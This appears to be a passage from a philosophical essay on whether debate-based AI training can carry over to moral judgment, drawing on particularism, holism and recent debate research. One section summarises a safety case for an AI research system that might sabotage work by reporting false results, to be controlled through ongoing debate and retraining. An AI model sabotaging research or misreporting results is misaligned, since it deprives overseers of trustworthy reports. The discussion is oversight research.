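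A network is a finite formula, since it is a long list of numbers with instructions for multiplying and adding them. If a network gave the right verdict in every possible case, it would refute the claim Berker attributes to particularists, that no finite formula leads from reasons to verdicts. No test could show that a network does this, because it could match good judges on a million cases and go wrong on the next. Particularists could also deny that the numbers amount to a moral principle. They and their opponents already agree that an endless table pairing each situation with its verdict wouldn't be one, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

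But a network that does well on new cases is much smaller than a table of all the cases it can handle, so it must be exploiting some regularity in them. Success would therefore be evidence for a pattern, though it wouldn't show that people could write the pattern down or use it. Training needs only that the pattern exists, so the learned judge could work just as well even if the generalist's more ambitious claim, that morality has principles we could state, is false.

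Debate requires more than correct judgments, because the model may have to explain them. Guarini remarks that if an account of what makes two cases alike is too complex for people to take in, they can't use it when they exchange reasons. A model might correctly match Maria's case to an earlier one but be unable to tell a judge how the two are alike.

### Reasons too large to recur

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Anthony Price with the worry that whole reasons may seldom recur. This worry matters more for training than for debate. It isn't a problem in a single debate, because the judge only has to know what counts in the present case, and can know that even if no similar case ever occurs again.

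A model in training has to learn from some cases how to judge others. Suppose a whole reason specifies whether each of twenty facts holds. There are then 2²⁰ possible combinations, a little over a million, and ten thousand debates, each about a different combination, would cover less than 1% of them. A model that learned only what each whole reason counts for would nearly always face a whole reason that was not in its training.

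A model can treat a new whole reason like the most similar old one only if it has some standard for which similarities are relevant. Guarini points out that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways, since the agent in each is not identical to one fish, nor to two fish, and so on. Maria's coerced promise shares nineteen of its twenty facts with a promise she gave freely, yet the two have opposite effects. An atomist who wants to explain learning this way must therefore say which parts of a whole reason matter most and how they interact, which is very close to describing reasons and modifiers again. Holists have an advantage here because they treat the promise and the threat as separate facts, and both occur in many other cases.

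### A safety case that excludes value judgements

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how debate might support a system in use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, say the argument isn't strong with current techniques and use it to identify what is missing.

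They don't assume that honesty learned in training will last, so in their plan debate continues while the system is in use. Every answer and action is debated, and the developers regularly retrain the system on the results. This differs considerably from the 2018 proposal, in which debate could stop when training did. With regular retraining, the system doesn't have to generalize very far from its training before somebody corrects it.

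Correction comes after the mistake, so the plan works only where a few mistakes do little damage. Buhl and colleagues quantify this with a bound from Christiano. Let *ρ* be the largest loss that any single decision can cause (not the stability limit, which has the same symbol), let *k* be the delay before retraining and let *T* be the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than *ρk*√*T*. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this bound, so the bound on the average loss per decision shrinks. That is reassuring if each decision is about office conduct and an employer can reverse it, but less so if a wrong decision about urgent surgery could kill a patient.

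The bound also applies only to total error, so a system with a low overall error rate could make all its errors in the rare cases where an unusual modifier changes the verdict.

Buhl and colleagues expect a simulated human judge to decide the debates. They require that people make only limited systematic errors and that the simulation adds only limited ones. Random errors matter less because they should average out during training. In mathematics, researchers can compare human judgments with known answers, but good results there may not carry over to fields without them. For those fields, their safety case includes only a check that judgments look roughly reasonable and avoid known biases. A learned judge that misses threats makes a systematic error, but it might well pass this check.

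The plan limits the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes questions that involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues think moral and emotional bias is probably less common in that field. So they do not claim in the safety case that debate training carries over to ethics.

It also lists a possible failure that Barnes and Christiano had noticed, that debaters may be unable to argue for what they know only from many examples. A model could still learn this kind of moral knowledge from cases, as networks do.

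### From checkable questions to looser ones

Most evidence about debate comes from questions with known answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tests debates about code and logic puzzles because a program can check the answers, though the longer-term goal is to apply debate to research proposals and experimental plans. Researchers hope that what a model learns on checkable questions will help it with questions that can't be checked.

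Jacob Pfau, one of the researchers behind the safety case, defended this hope in 2025 in the discussion below *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post introducing their protocol. He wrote that experience with current models already gives strong grounds to expect them to generalise usably from verifiable subjects to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next. He thought it was still unclear how much it would take to make this generalisation more reliable by training with debate.

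Barnes had started the exchange by doubting that the new protocol should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments. She replied to Pfau that the protocol didn't solve her original examples, but she didn't address his claim about generalisation. Nobody in the exchange offered evidence for that claim beyond experience of using the models, and nobody mentioned ethics.

Pfau also proposed a test that falls between the two kinds of question. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it uses a certain other theorem. The judge doesn't see the proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the judge has to consider which proof a textbook would naturally give. This calls for something like taste, but the question has a definite answer. A moral question also calls for judgment, but there is no textbook to check the answer against.

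Success with research advice would be only weak evidence of success with moral advice. Which experiment to run is a loose question, but the experimenter eventually finds out whether the choice was good. The employer who clears Nadia's manager may never find out whether that decision was right.

Direct evidence on models' moral judgment is mixed at best, and most of it concerns changes in presentation that shouldn't affect the verdict. The 2025 studies by Carro and colleagues and by Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that rewording a question or reordering the answers could change a model's moral verdict even when the facts stayed the same. Both tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

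Steady verdicts alone wouldn't be enough, since a model that always said "keep your promise" would give them too. Neither study varied one morally relevant fact at a time to see whether the verdict changed accordingly. To test whether training carries over to new cases, researchers could train a model on debates in which threats cancel promises, with no cases of fraud in the training data. They would then ask it, without a debate, about promises obtained by fraud. They would also change details that don't matter, such as the colour of the removal van. If the model changed its verdict for the fraud but not for the van, it would have learned something that applies beyond its training cases.
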